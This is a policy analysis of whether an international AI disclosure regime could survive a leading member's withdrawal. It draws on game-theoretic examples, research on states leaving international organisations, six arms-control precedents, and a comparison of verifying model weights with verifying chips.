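This pessimism applies only partly to AI, because few countries can train frontier models and a disclosure regime can keep its reports from outsiders. Under a members-only rule, the payoff to a smaller party that leaves while the leader is in falls from 5 to 0, and the payoff to a leader that receives the independent benefit falls from 2 to 0.

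A members-only rule won't stop every leak. The departed leader remembers what it has read, and it may have spies or a friendly member that passes reports on. If *p* is the chance that it can still read the reports, and its doing so lowers each remaining party's payoff by 2, then staying is worth 1 − 2*p* on average. With these numbers, the four would stay as long as they thought *p* was below one half, so the rule can leak quite a lot without giving them reason to leave.

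Secrecy would weaken public trust, one of the independent benefits, because the public has little reason to trust reports it can't see. An inspectorate could keep the reports secret but publish its verdict on each member, which would probably preserve some of that trust.

Parties can also reduce what they lose by disclosing, whoever reads the disclosures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes "structured transparency", in which the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, and withhold model weights, training data and everything else. If this reduced each party's loss from disclosing from 4 to 2.5, the four remaining parties would each gain 0.5 even if disclosing brought no independent benefit. Amodo is an engineering firm building a pilot of such a system, so it has a stake in the idea. Cryptography could in principle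 go further and prove that a statement about an AI system is true without revealing anything else. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, favour this kind of tool but concede that such proofs still require too much computation for all but fairly narrow uses.

### Why limits on development are harder to keep

If a treaty also limits training, the others lose more than the leader's information when it leaves, because they fall further behind it each year that they obey the limit.

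Suppose the leader leaves, and the four remaining parties each gain 1 unit of benefit a year from staying, but their treaty also contains a limit. As the leader pulls ahead, the harm the limit does to each of them grows from 1 unit in the first year to 2 in the second and 3 in the third, so they break even in the first year and lose from then on. The leader's exit may speed this up, since the others could reasonably infer that it expects to win a race.

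Governments already consider whether rivals would accept the same limits, even when those limits don't exist yet. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse quote an interview in which Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the US would consider pausing frontier AI if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of an institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, expects the same pressure under its own proposed agreement. If one state rushes to build superintelligence, the others will probably try to sabotage the project. But members that own computing hardware and doubt the sabotage will work may abandon the agreement and join the race. The team also describes slower ways for a country outside the agreement to weaken a halt. Researchers may move there, its firms may undercut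 members' firms by spending less on safety, and members may secretly move forbidden work to its territory.

The team's main answer is to deny chips to non-members, which is plausible while the coalition controls the supply chain. The team accepts that a large member leaving with its chips is an outsized risk, and for that case it relies on exit duties much like those in the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

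A disclosure regime will inherit this weakness if negotiators put reporting and limits into one treaty. Under the Vienna Convention's presumption against partial exit, a state that could no longer accept the limits would have to leave the reporting rules too, unless the treaty provided otherwise. With two separate agreements, reporting could continue after the limits failed.

### What outlasts a dominant member

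Keohane argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. The monetary and trade organisations that the United States helped build after the Second World War outlasted its dominance of the world economy. By then officials in different governments knew one another, exchanged information routinely, and had rules that made the next agreement easier to reach.

Set-up costs partly explain why states might stay in a regime they wouldn't have started without the leader. Suppose that creating an inspectorate costs each party a one-off 5. Four small states that would each gain 1 a year from it would need five years to recover that cost, and may never start. But if five states have already paid and the leader then leaves, the other four still gain 1 a year each by continuing, and they can't recover the 5 by stopping. They would still have reason to leave if continuing cost more than it brought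 in.

This is hard to apply to withdrawal because the United States became weaker but remained a member of those organisations. It broke the Bretton Woods currency rules in August 1971 but kept taking part in the institutions around them. Keohane also grants that both regimes weakened during the 1970s. Governments used "voluntary" export limits to get around trade rules without openly breaching them. Hollowing out a disclosure regime in this way could be about as damaging as exit. In *After Exit*, Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) studies American withdrawal directly and observes that some institutions decay afterwards while others prove resilient. His explanation centres on alternative leaders and the institution's authority.

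The broadest data on what happens after an exit come from von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*. They followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, and tested whether a withdrawal made death more likely in the following year. Withdrawal by an average member made no detectable difference, and neither did the withdrawal of several members. (In an earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, they had found that several departures do raise the risk, so this result may be sensitive to the data and methods.)

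It mattered much more who left. After a founding member withdrew, an organisation's risk of death was about five times as high, although the uncertainty is large: the 95% range runs from roughly 1.4 to 20 times. The departure of an economically powerful member, by contrast, went with longer survival. Of the 51 organisations that lost one, 44 survived and five died. (The study doesn't count mergers and replacements as deaths, which may account for the other two.)

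The estimated effect of losing a powerful member is so extreme that it implies a death risk of practically zero. An estimate like that usually means that no organisation in the sample died in the year after such an exit, so it is weak evidence that losing a powerful member helps an organisation. The United States would probably be both a founder and the most powerful member of a disclosure regime for frontier AI, so the results for founders and powerful members imply opposite effects for its exit, the case that matters most.

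These results are also hard to apply to disclosure because the study counts an organisation as dead only if it has fewer than three members, has held no plenary meeting for ten years, or has dissolved its secretariat. This is close to a test of legal survival, which an organisation can pass while supplying almost no information. In 1986, when the United States considered leaving the International Coffee Organization, observers said that the body could not function effectively without the world's largest coffee importer. The United States left in 1993 and returned in 2005. The organisation survived, but we can't infer from this that it functioned effectively in the meantime.

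The closest match to the five-party example is perhaps the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that produced bauxite, an aluminium ore. Australia, which produced 30% of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it would leave. Without Australia, the association lacked money and market power, and the remaining members dissolved it. Prices contributed to the end of several commodity organisations, so Australia's exit was probably not the only reason this one dissolved.

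The kind of organisation also seems to matter. Compared with economic organisations, technical and scientific ones ceased to exist at about half the rate, and security ones at about 1.7 times the rate, although the security result is only borderline significant. An AI disclosure body would have features of both technical and security organisations.

An organisation can survive one member's departure and still lose others afterwards. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that most exits are one-offs, but that others become more likely when a powerful state leaves. The UN Industrial Development Organization shows both patterns. The United States, which provided a quarter of the budget, left in 1996. The organisation cut staff and restructured, Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark promised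 extra money. Then Britain left in 2012, and eight states, including Denmark, followed over the next five years.

Those eight may have been following Britain, or they may have shared its complaints. If members of an AI disclosure regime leave because the leader did, better membership benefits might persuade them to stay, but if all of them have concluded that disclosure is too dangerous, keeping the leader in would only delay the others' exits.

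States also have reasons to stay that have little to do with what a regime provides. Keohane points out that a government belongs to many regimes, and that breaking with one can damage its standing in the others. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite research which found that states that left economic organisations were less likely to make bilateral trade agreements the following year. A good reputation is plausibly part of the independent benefit of 2. That part may shrink once the leader has left, because a state that leaves afterwards can blame the leader.

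### Rules meant to deter exit

Under a minimum-participation rule, a treaty takes effect only once enough states have joined. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why countries that could profit from staying out would accept such a rule. In their game, countries choose the minimum themselves, and a stable group forms that includes some countries but not all. The rule helps because a country that is needed to reach the minimum can't benefit from the others' efforts by staying out. Most environmental treaties have such a rule, but according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), researchers knew little about how well it works.

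Under a stricter version, which applies throughout the treaty's life, the five-party treaty would lapse as soon as any member left. A smaller party would then have a strong reason to stay even if all reports were public, because after its exit there would be no new reports to read. The rule gives the leader much less reason to stay, since its total was only 0, or 2 with the independent benefit. If the leader left, the treaty would also end for the other four, who would each have gained 1 a year by continuing without it.

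Those four could sign a new treaty the next day, which weakens the threat to dissolve the regime. In one of Barrett's models, punishments must be "renegotiation-proof", meaning the parties won't all prefer to call them off when the time comes. The threat fails this test if the remaining members would gain by continuing, and the leader can work that out in advance. If they would lose, the threat is believable but adds nothing, since they would leave anyway.

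The treaty could require all five parties, including the leader, to join before it enters into force, but only three for it to remain in force. This would preserve most of the deterrent against free-riding at the start.

States can also attach conditions to their participation. *Earth stewardship* explains that in climate policy, if each country prefers to do its part provided that most others commit to theirs, countries are less tempted to defect, and the dilemma becomes a problem of coordination. Countries then all take part if they expect the others to, and all stay out if they expect the others to stay out.

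Whether the four smaller parties keep disclosing after the leader leaves depends on the condition each has set. Suppose each has promised to disclose as long as at least three others do. After the exit each still has three others, so all four continue. Now suppose they instead require four, three, two and one others respectively. The party that requires four stops at once. This leaves the party that requires three with only two others, so it stops as well. The party that requires two then has only one other, so it stops, and the last party stops because no others remain. The regime collapses even though these conditions are easier to meet on average (2.5 others compared with 3).

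A rival would understandably want to promise disclosure only "as long as the United States does," but that wording would end the regime as soon as the United States withdrew, even if the other members preferred to continue. Negotiators could instead attach the automatic trigger to penalties, as with the sanctions snapback in the Iran nuclear deal, so that the reporting duties stay in force after a withdrawal.

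Membership benefits make staying more valuable without making anyone's participation depend on the leader's. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer faced the threat of trade restrictions, and the economist William Nordhaus has proposed a climate agreement whose members give one another trade benefits that outsiders don't get. For AI, the MIRI team suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, helping poorer countries with the costs, and banning imports of AI services from non-members.

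Whether the remaining parties stay depends largely on who supplies the benefit. If the independent benefit of 2 consists of access to American chips, it may disappear when the United States leaves, putting the remaining parties back at −1. The leader could even offer chips to any country that followed it out. Access to a market that the remaining members control is a much better reason to stay. But an import ban on the leader's AI services would also deprive the members of the best models. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes a similar effect in the theory of environmental treaties, where a coalition that reduces its efforts after a departure punishes itself as well as the leaver.

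A financial incentive to stay might depend less on the leader's membership. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a climate treaty in which refunds give members a reason to comply and remove the incentive to exit. A disclosure regime could similarly take a deposit from each party when it joins and repay it in yearly instalments while the party keeps reporting. If the treaty also divided a leaver's remaining deposit among the others, a leader that left with 8 still in the fund would give each of the four remaining parties an extra 2 when they needed a reason to stay. That would cover only one year, and the scheme requires the leader to pay in, which a state that expects to leave will be reluctant to do.

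### Would a confident leader belong at all?

The leader in the five-party example reads four reports worth 1 each and loses 4 by sharing its own, so it gains nothing from the exchange even when everyone takes part. Its real loss from sharing is probably larger than the others', since it has more to give away. If that loss were 7, the leader would be 3 worse off each year, or 1 worse off with the independent benefit. Keohane sees the same problem in agreements to share research. Weak states are keener to join than strong ones because they have much to gain and little to give, but the agreements fail unless strong states join too.

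A leader that expects its advantage to last won't worry much about losing the others' reports, so it wouldn't join, or would leave once it became confident. The leader, whose exit could end the regime, would then be a member only while it was unsure of its lead.

A leader that doubts it will stay ahead may well join. Suppose it loses 3 each year it leads and gains a net 5 each year it is behind (a loss of 4 and a gain of 9). It breaks even if it expects to be behind in three years out of eight. Keohane compares joining a regime to choosing from behind a partial "veil of ignorance", because governments can't predict their future position very accurately. But the current leader benefits later only if the next leader also stays, and the next leader will face the same temptation to leave.

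Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that countries in relative decline withdraw from international organisations more often, which gives some reason to doubt that the most confident states are the most likely to leave. They argue that a declining state's bargaining power is at its peak, so it threatens to leave while the threat is still effective, whereas a rising state can wait and renegotiate from a stronger position. By some calculations, states carry out only about 10% of their threats to withdraw. If AI follows this pattern, a leader with a shrinking lead is the party most likely to withdraw or threaten to, and it may mainly want better terms. The comparison is loose, since these data measure a country's power in general and few of the organisations dealt with a technology race.

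A confident leader may also want disclosure for reasons other than seeing its rivals' reports, such as preventing them from mistaking an accident for an attack. Kyle Chan thinks confidence made Trump readier to approve talks with China, which fits this better than the idea that leaders stay away. But verified reports on the leader's largest training runs would require much more of it than talks, which require very little.

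## What happened to arms-control inspections after a party left

If the five-party example is right, the states that remain after an exit keep cooperating only if they still get enough from one another. Six arms-control agreements provide real cases in which states opened missile bases, nuclear plants or airspace to outsiders, and a major party later withdrew or suspended its cooperation. In some cases almost nothing continued, while in others inspections went on for decades without the state that had left.

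### New START: one warhead below the limit

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, entered into force on 5 February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. One missile can carry several warheads under its nose cone, and satellite photographs of its silo don't show how many.

The treaty therefore combined reports with visits. Twice a year, each side declared its total number of warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. Between declarations, it notified the other side when missiles moved in or out of service. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base, receive a list of how many warheads each missile there carried, and inspect one missile of their choice. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the visits could also deter lying, since an inspector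 might expose a false list. For example, if a state misreported one missile in twenty and inspectors chose at random, they would have a 40% chance of finding at least one false entry in ten visits and a 79% chance in thirty visits over three years.

Inspections stopped well before the treaty ended. Both sides paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. On 28 February 2023, Russia notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped sending data and notifications the same day. Fortune (2023) reported that US officials had offered to keep sending their own figures but withheld them once Russia said it would send none. From 1 June, the United States withheld notifications too. In a two-party treaty, such retaliation affects only the party that stopped cooperating, but it did not persuade Russia to resume cooperation.

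Russia promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits and to continue giving notice of ballistic missile launches, which a separate 1988 agreement also covers. A US official confirmed this promise in remarks quoted in NTI's *Risky Business*. In December 2024 Russia repeated its promise about the limits but declined to discuss American doubts or provide information that might resolve them.

American knowledge of the Russian arsenal worsened in stages. In the last data exchange, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one fewer than the limit, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. The U.S. government judged that Russia was likely still under the limit at the end of 2022. For 2024, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by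 a small number for part of the year.

Satellites and other national means of verification were enough to rule out a big violation, so the missing inspections mattered mainly for detecting small ones. The same uncertainty would have been much less of a problem if Russia had last declared 1,200 warheads, well below the treaty limit. Small uncertainties also matter for the AI developer just below 10^26 operations, because it is so close to the threshold. A few extra warheads make little difference to an arsenal of Russia's size, and the State Department did not find that Russia's non-compliance threatened US national security. It also conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt.

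New START expired on 5 February 2026, after the parties had used its only permitted extension. Russia's suspension had by then given the treaty's American opponents an argument for letting it expire. Mast (2026), who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote with colleagues that it no longer advanced meaningful arms control with Russia. Russia had promised to stay within the limits for the treaty's last three years, but no one could fully verify that it did.

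### INF: the inspections ended 18 years before the exit

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's observation. The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect ended in 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect.

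In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied the charge and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres, just below the banned range. Neither side had inspection rights left to help settle the dispute. Russia displayed the missile's launch canister to foreign officers in January 2019, but American officials stayed away, arguing that a static display couldn't establish how far the missile could fly. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

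The US withdrawal from the INF Treaty ended the treaty's missile ban and the joint commission where the two sides could argue about violations. It didn't stop any inspections, because they had already ended. Russia then said it would not deploy the missiles the treaty had banned unless the United States did so first. Nobody verified this promise under any agreed procedure, and Russia abandoned it on 4 August 2025.

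Continued inspections might not have exposed the missile, because the old ones had served mainly to confirm that the banned missiles were gone and that declared sites stayed inactive. A new missile tested elsewhere could have escaped them. But inspections would have given the two governments findings to argue about besides secret American intelligence. The negotiators had treated the destruction of existing missiles as the part that needed checking. An AI treaty would make a similar mistake if it ended data-centre inspections after a few years but required reporting indefinitely, with no inspections to check the reports.

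### Conventional forces in Europe: sixteen years without Russia

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Members exchanged detailed data every year and inspected one another's bases. Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* reports that they destroyed more than 70,000 pieces of equipment, though it notes that estimates start at 50,000.

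Russia's suspension of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe took effect on 12 December 2007. Russia ended inspections and notifications, and stopped supplying data in the detail the treaty required. It still offered its total holdings as a sign of "good will", and attended the members' consultative group in Vienna until March 2015. The totals were a poor substitute because the treaty was meant to prevent large surprise attacks, and a country can prepare for one by massing its existing tanks near a border, which leaves its total unchanged.

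The other members continued to implement the treaty. NATO governments also kept fulfilling their obligations towards Russia until 2011, while they tried to negotiate its return. When those talks failed, they stopped implementing the treaty in relation to Russia but continued with everyone else. The exchange among the remaining members continued for almost 16 years after Russia's suspension.

Of the six cases, this is the best evidence that a regime need not collapse quickly when its dominant member leaves. Russia had the largest forces in the region and was the state NATO members most wanted to inspect. But the other members already had trained inspectors and working procedures, and several worried about neighbours other than Russia, as Armenia and Azerbaijan did about each other.

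Russia's formal withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, and NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty. Graef reports that 19 of the 29 remaining parties had formally notified their suspension by the end of the year. NATO said its members could not keep abiding by the treaty while Russia did not. But Russia had not been abiding by it since 2007, so its formal withdrawal can hardly be the whole cause. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a more important one. Ukraine effectively stopped implementing the treaty at that point, and Poland stopped applying it to Belarus in March 2023 because Belarus supported the invasion.

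Some inspections continued even after the suspensions. According to the German government's arms-control report for 2025, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, German teams led four CFE-style inspections that year, and allied teams carried out five in Germany, under bilateral arrangements intended to preserve their skills. All nine took place in NATO countries, so they provided no information about Russia, but they would make it easier to restart a wider regime if Russia ever returned.

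### Open Skies: fear of a former member

Under the Treaty on Open Skies, in force since 1 January 2002, members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's entire territory and share the pictures. The treaty had 34 members when the United States left on 22 November 2020. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Russia had since 2010 barred flights near its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. Russia argued that the regions were independent states, so a rule against flights within 10 kilometres of a non-member's border applied. The United States and others rejected that interpretation.

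After the United States left the Treaty on Open Skies, Russia said it feared that the remaining NATO members would pass their pictures of Russia to Washington. It demanded legally binding promises that they would not do so and that they would allow flights over US bases on their territory. Sixteen European states refused on 30 December 2020 but offered to keep talking, as Graef recounts in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. Russia began its withdrawal procedures in January 2021 and said it might reconsider if the United States returned. The United States declined, and Russia left on 18 December 2021.

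Russia's stated fear was the same as the one in the five-party example, that a departed leader would keep reading the others' reports. It may also have been an excuse, since by then Russia had stopped its own flights and introduced quarantine rules that made foreign flights practically impossible. Either way, members of an AI regime would be wise to agree, before anyone leaves, on who may pass information to a former member.

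The other 32 members pledged to continue, but they lost the flights that many of them valued most. Nearly a third of all flights, and more than half of Canada's, had gone over Russia and Belarus, which the treaty treated as a single territory. In 2021 the members couldn't agree on how to divide the next year's flights, and Sweden stopped leasing out its aircraft, which made participation harder for states without their own.

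Belarus stayed in the treaty but couldn't use it, because it had always flown with Russian aircraft. A Belarusian diplomat complained in *MFA* (2025), a report by the state news agency BelTA, that Germany and Romania had declined to discuss lending it any. He also said the two exits removed 80% of the treaty's territory, which looks too high. Russia and the United States cover about 27 million square kilometres, while the remaining members, with Canada and Greenland, cover more than 18 million. That makes the loss nearer 60%, although western Russia has more military forces to observe than Greenland does.

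Open Skies flights continued after Russia withdrew. Germany took part in twelve observation and training flights in 2025, according to the Deutscher Bundestag document. Eight were over NATO members, two over Georgia and two over Bosnia and Herzegovina. Katarina Kertysova of the European Leadership Network argued that flights over Georgia, Bosnia and Ukraine were still worth having, as were special flights in a crisis like the one in Ukraine in 2014 (Arms Control Association, *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws*). These flights are useful, but much less so than flights over the treaty's two largest military powers.

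### Iran: the inspectors stayed when the United States left

In the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union, Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The deal capped that share at 3.67%, which is enough for most power reactors, while weapons use about 90%.

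Before the 2015 nuclear deal, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit Iran's declared nuclear sites under a safeguards agreement that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required. The deal added daily access to the main enrichment plant, cameras in the workshops that made centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), and a procedure for visiting suspicious undeclared sites.

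When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, the IAEA's inspections continued unchanged. Iran lost the deal's economic benefit, because renewed American sanctions frightened off European companies as well. It kept to the main limits for another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019. It did not cut the deal's additional inspections until 23 February 2021, so inspectors had full access for two years and nine months after the American exit. Some cameras continued recording after that, but Iran kept the recordings and promised to release them only if sanctions ended. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras.

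The IAEA could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had built, but under the older safeguards agreement it still entered the declared enrichment plants and regularly published figures for the uranium stockpile. This supports putting an AI regime's reporting duties in a separate agreement.

US officials usually defined Iran's breakout time as the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, though building the bomb would take longer. They estimated it at two to three months before the deal, about a year under it, and one or two weeks by July 2024. Most of the drop came from Iran's larger stockpile and better centrifuges rather than from the lost cameras. The shorter breakout time also made the remaining inspections less useful, because if inspectors come once a month, a two-week breakout can begin and end between their visits.

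In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors left in early July. The agency estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began, but it could not verify what had happened to the material. The US withdrawal from the nuclear deal had weakened inspections over several years, and the war and Iran's response ended most of what remained within weeks.

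### How sanctions snapback worked

The Iran deal also had an automatic penalty, known as snapback. In 2015 the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran through Resolution 2231, but let any participant in the deal bring them back by notifying the Council of significant non-performance. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally veto new sanctions, but under snapback a veto could only block the vote to keep the old ones lifted. Russia or China therefore could not protect Iran with a veto, and a single Western veto was enough to let the sanctions return.

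The United States tried to use snapback, the Iran nuclear deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, in August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected, mostly because they thought a state that had left no longer counted as a participant. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later, although Russia, China and Iran rejected the move as unlawful.

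The snapback clause survived the exit of the most powerful participant, and the remaining states were able to use it. But its expiry on 18 October 2025 pushed the Europeans to act before then, even though talks about restoring inspections were under way. Sanctions also provide no information about where the uranium is. Iran's cooperation with the inspectors got worse after sanctions returned, so snapback may have been more useful as a threat than in practice.

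### North Korea: one state dark, the rest still inspected

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material. Seals and cameras at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex had shown that a stock of spent reactor fuel was not being turned into plutonium for bombs. The IAEA lost this source of information when North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors at the end of December 2002. North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

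Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in July 2007 under a new political deal, but North Korea expelled them in April 2009. Outsiders have since relied mostly on satellite pictures, seismic readings and intelligence. These methods can miss a great deal. In November 2010 North Korea showed the visiting American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges, inside a building that satellites had photographed many times. By 2025, according to the Deutscher Bundestag report on that year, the IAEA had evidence of three enrichment plants that were presumably making highly enriched uranium.

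The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived almost undamaged among its other members. About 190 states belonged to it, and by the end of 2025 none besides North Korea had announced a withdrawal. The members never settled whether North Korea had left lawfully. At a treaty meeting in 2003, the chair took custody of North Korea's nameplate so that delegates wouldn't have to decide.

After North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, South Korea and Japan had the most reason to reconsider their own promises not to build nuclear weapons. Both stayed in the treaty, probably more because of American security guarantees than because of the inspections. Most other members still wanted largely the same thing from the treaty, which was evidence that their neighbours weren't building bombs.

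### What separates the cases

| Agreement | Members before the exit | Inspectors | Who left or suspended | What continued afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New START | 2 | The parties | Russia, 2023 | Promised limits, for 3 years |
| INF | 2 main parties | The parties, until 2001 | United States, 2019 | Promised Russian restraint, for 6 years |
| CFE | 30 | The parties | Russia, 2007 | Inspections among the others, for almost 16 years |
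| Open Skies | 34 | The parties | United States, 2020; Russia, 2021 | Flights among 32 members, still running in 2025 |
| Iran deal | 7 states | IAEA | United States, 2018 | Full access, for 2 years and 9 months |
| NPT | About 190 | IAEA | North Korea, 2003 | Inspections in other states, still running in 2025 |

When one party leaves a two-member agreement, the other has nobody to exchange information with, and at most a promise to comply can continue. All four larger agreements kept some inspections going for years after a party left. The number of remaining members alone doesn't show how useful those inspections were. The 32 members of Open Skies still conduct flights but can no longer observe Russia from the air, while the NPT's loss of one member was far less visible and left most of that treaty's work intact.

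The effect of a withdrawal depended largely on whether the state that left was the one the others wanted to inspect. Russia was that state for NATO in the CFE and Open Skies treaties and for the United States in New START, and information about it fell sharply each time. In the Iran deal, by contrast, the United States left and the inspected state stayed, so information kept flowing until Iran chose to reduce it. The United States would probably be both the main source of benefits in an AI regime and the main object of inspection, so its exit would reduce both the benefits to the remaining parties and the information they receive.

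An independent inspectorate helped in Iran because its inspectors did not work for the United States, which would have brought American inspectors home when it left the deal in 2018. An independent agency might also have eased Russia's complaint about Open Skies, since it could promise to keep raw images from a former member more credibly than that member's allies could. But the IAEA could not stay in North Korea in 2002 or in Iran's bombed plants in 2025 once the host government refused. An inspectorate protects a regime against the exit of a state that pays for it or benefits from it, but does little when the inspected state refuses access.

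Six cases are too few to separate these causes with any confidence. Only three states account for all the departures in the table, and Russia's relations with the West shaped four of the six agreements. The invasion of Ukraine damaged both the CFE and New START, so those two treaties aren't independent tests of treaty design.

### Did intrusive verification make agreements last?

Deeper inspections might help an arms-control agreement last longer, because members can catch small violations before suspicion grows, or make it break sooner, because each inspection is another thing to refuse. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, seems to offer a way to test this. It uses a database at Uppsala University to rate 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification.

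The score combines six features of an agreement: how many verification mechanisms it has, how deep the access goes, whether inspectors are independent, whether inspections start automatically or a party can delay or refuse them, what it says about national technical means, and how many phases of a weapon's life it covers. The researchers chose the weights, giving the most to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access (2 each), followed by automatic triggers and phase coverage (1.5 each). Their online tool lets users change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

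START I, the 1991 treaty that New START eventually replaced, has the highest score, 58.69. New START scores 56.84, the INF Treaty 53.74, the Iran deal 48.82 and Open Skies 36.47. The treaties at the low end are the Biological Weapons Convention (18.82), which has no inspection system; the Antarctic Treaty (17.35); and the Seabed Treaty (13.82), which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor.

Wan and colleagues wanted to know whether states verify more dangerous weapons more strictly. On average they do, by about 14 points, but the exceptions are large, and the researchers think political conditions explain them better than danger does. The top treaties were mostly bargains between Washington and Moscow, where each side had the means and the motive to demand strict checks. Agreements with many members tended to get weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. (The Iran deal is only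 a partial exception, since its seven states agreed to inspect just one of them.)

These scores don't measure how long agreements last, but it is easy to compare the two. Of the eight agreements just named, the four with the highest scores have all ended or collapsed, and the four with the lowest are still in force. If scores were unrelated to survival, there would be a 1 in 70 chance of this split. This looks like strong evidence that intrusive verification shortens a treaty's life.

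Those eight cases are not a random sample, because the researchers named them as the highest scorers or as striking exceptions. Three of the four that ended were between the same two states, so their outcomes are partly linked. START I and New START also had expiry dates from the beginning, and each ran for its full 15 years, so their ending was not a failure of durability.

The low-scoring agreements were also easier to keep. Few governments have wanted to put nuclear weapons on the seabed, so a ban on doing so can last for decades without anyone testing it. States tend to demand intrusive inspections when they distrust each other and the weapons matter, and treaties also tend to break down under those conditions. Agreements with deep inspections could therefore end sooner even if the inspections helped.

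The scores also rate only the text of each treaty. New START still scores 56.84, although nobody carried out an inspection under it for more than five years before it ended. A study of durability would have to record when inspectors' access stopped, when data sharing stopped and when the treaty ended, because for New START these happened in three different years.

A fairer comparison holds the parties constant. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) had another treaty with no expiry date, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles. Each side verified compliance with satellites and other national means, without on-site inspections. The treaty lasted almost 30 years before the United States withdrew in 2002. The INF Treaty, which had some of the most intrusive inspections ever negotiated, lasted 31 years before the United States withdrew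 from it too.

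## How verifying software differs from verifying weapons

Inspectors in arms control mostly check physical objects such as missiles, tanks and centrifuges, but a trained AI model is a computer file. When its owner leaves a disclosure regime, the other parties lose track of a file that they could never photograph and that the owner can copy in under an hour. The chips used to train the model are much more like the objects that treaties traditionally cover, so whether a regime can survive a withdrawal depends heavily on whether it tries to check models or chips.

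### Four objects compared

The table compares a missile in its silo, a fermenter (a tank for growing microbes), the weights of a trained model, and the computing cluster that trained them.

| Question | Missile in a silo | Fermenter | Model weights | Computing cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes | Yes | Only the copies they know about | Yes |
| Can the owner copy it? | Only by building another | The tank slowly, the microbes quickly | Exactly, at almost no cost | Only by getting more chips |
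| Can outsiders see it? | They can see the silo | They can see the building | No | They can see the building and its power supply |
| Can they tell it from permitted uses? | Usually | Not from the equipment | Not from the file | Not from outside |
| Can others confirm its destruction? | Yes | The tank, but not every culture | No | Yes |

A missile silo stays in one place, can be photographed by satellite, and is easy to tell from a factory. A fermenter is harder to judge because, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, it may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Inspectors can watch workers cut up the tank, but a scientist with one hidden vial can grow the microbes again.

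Model weights are harder to verify than weapons in almost every respect. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be transferred over a ten-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes. Each copy works as well as the original. The file is a long list of numbers, so inspectors have to run the model to learn what it can do, and the same model may write software for a bank and for an army. Inspectors who watch an engineer delete the file still don't know whether another copy exists.

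Among weapons, microbes are the most similar to model weights, because they also multiply from a tiny sample. But someone has to transport the microbes, keep them alive and grow them, while weights can be sent across a border over a network. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that the spread of released weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

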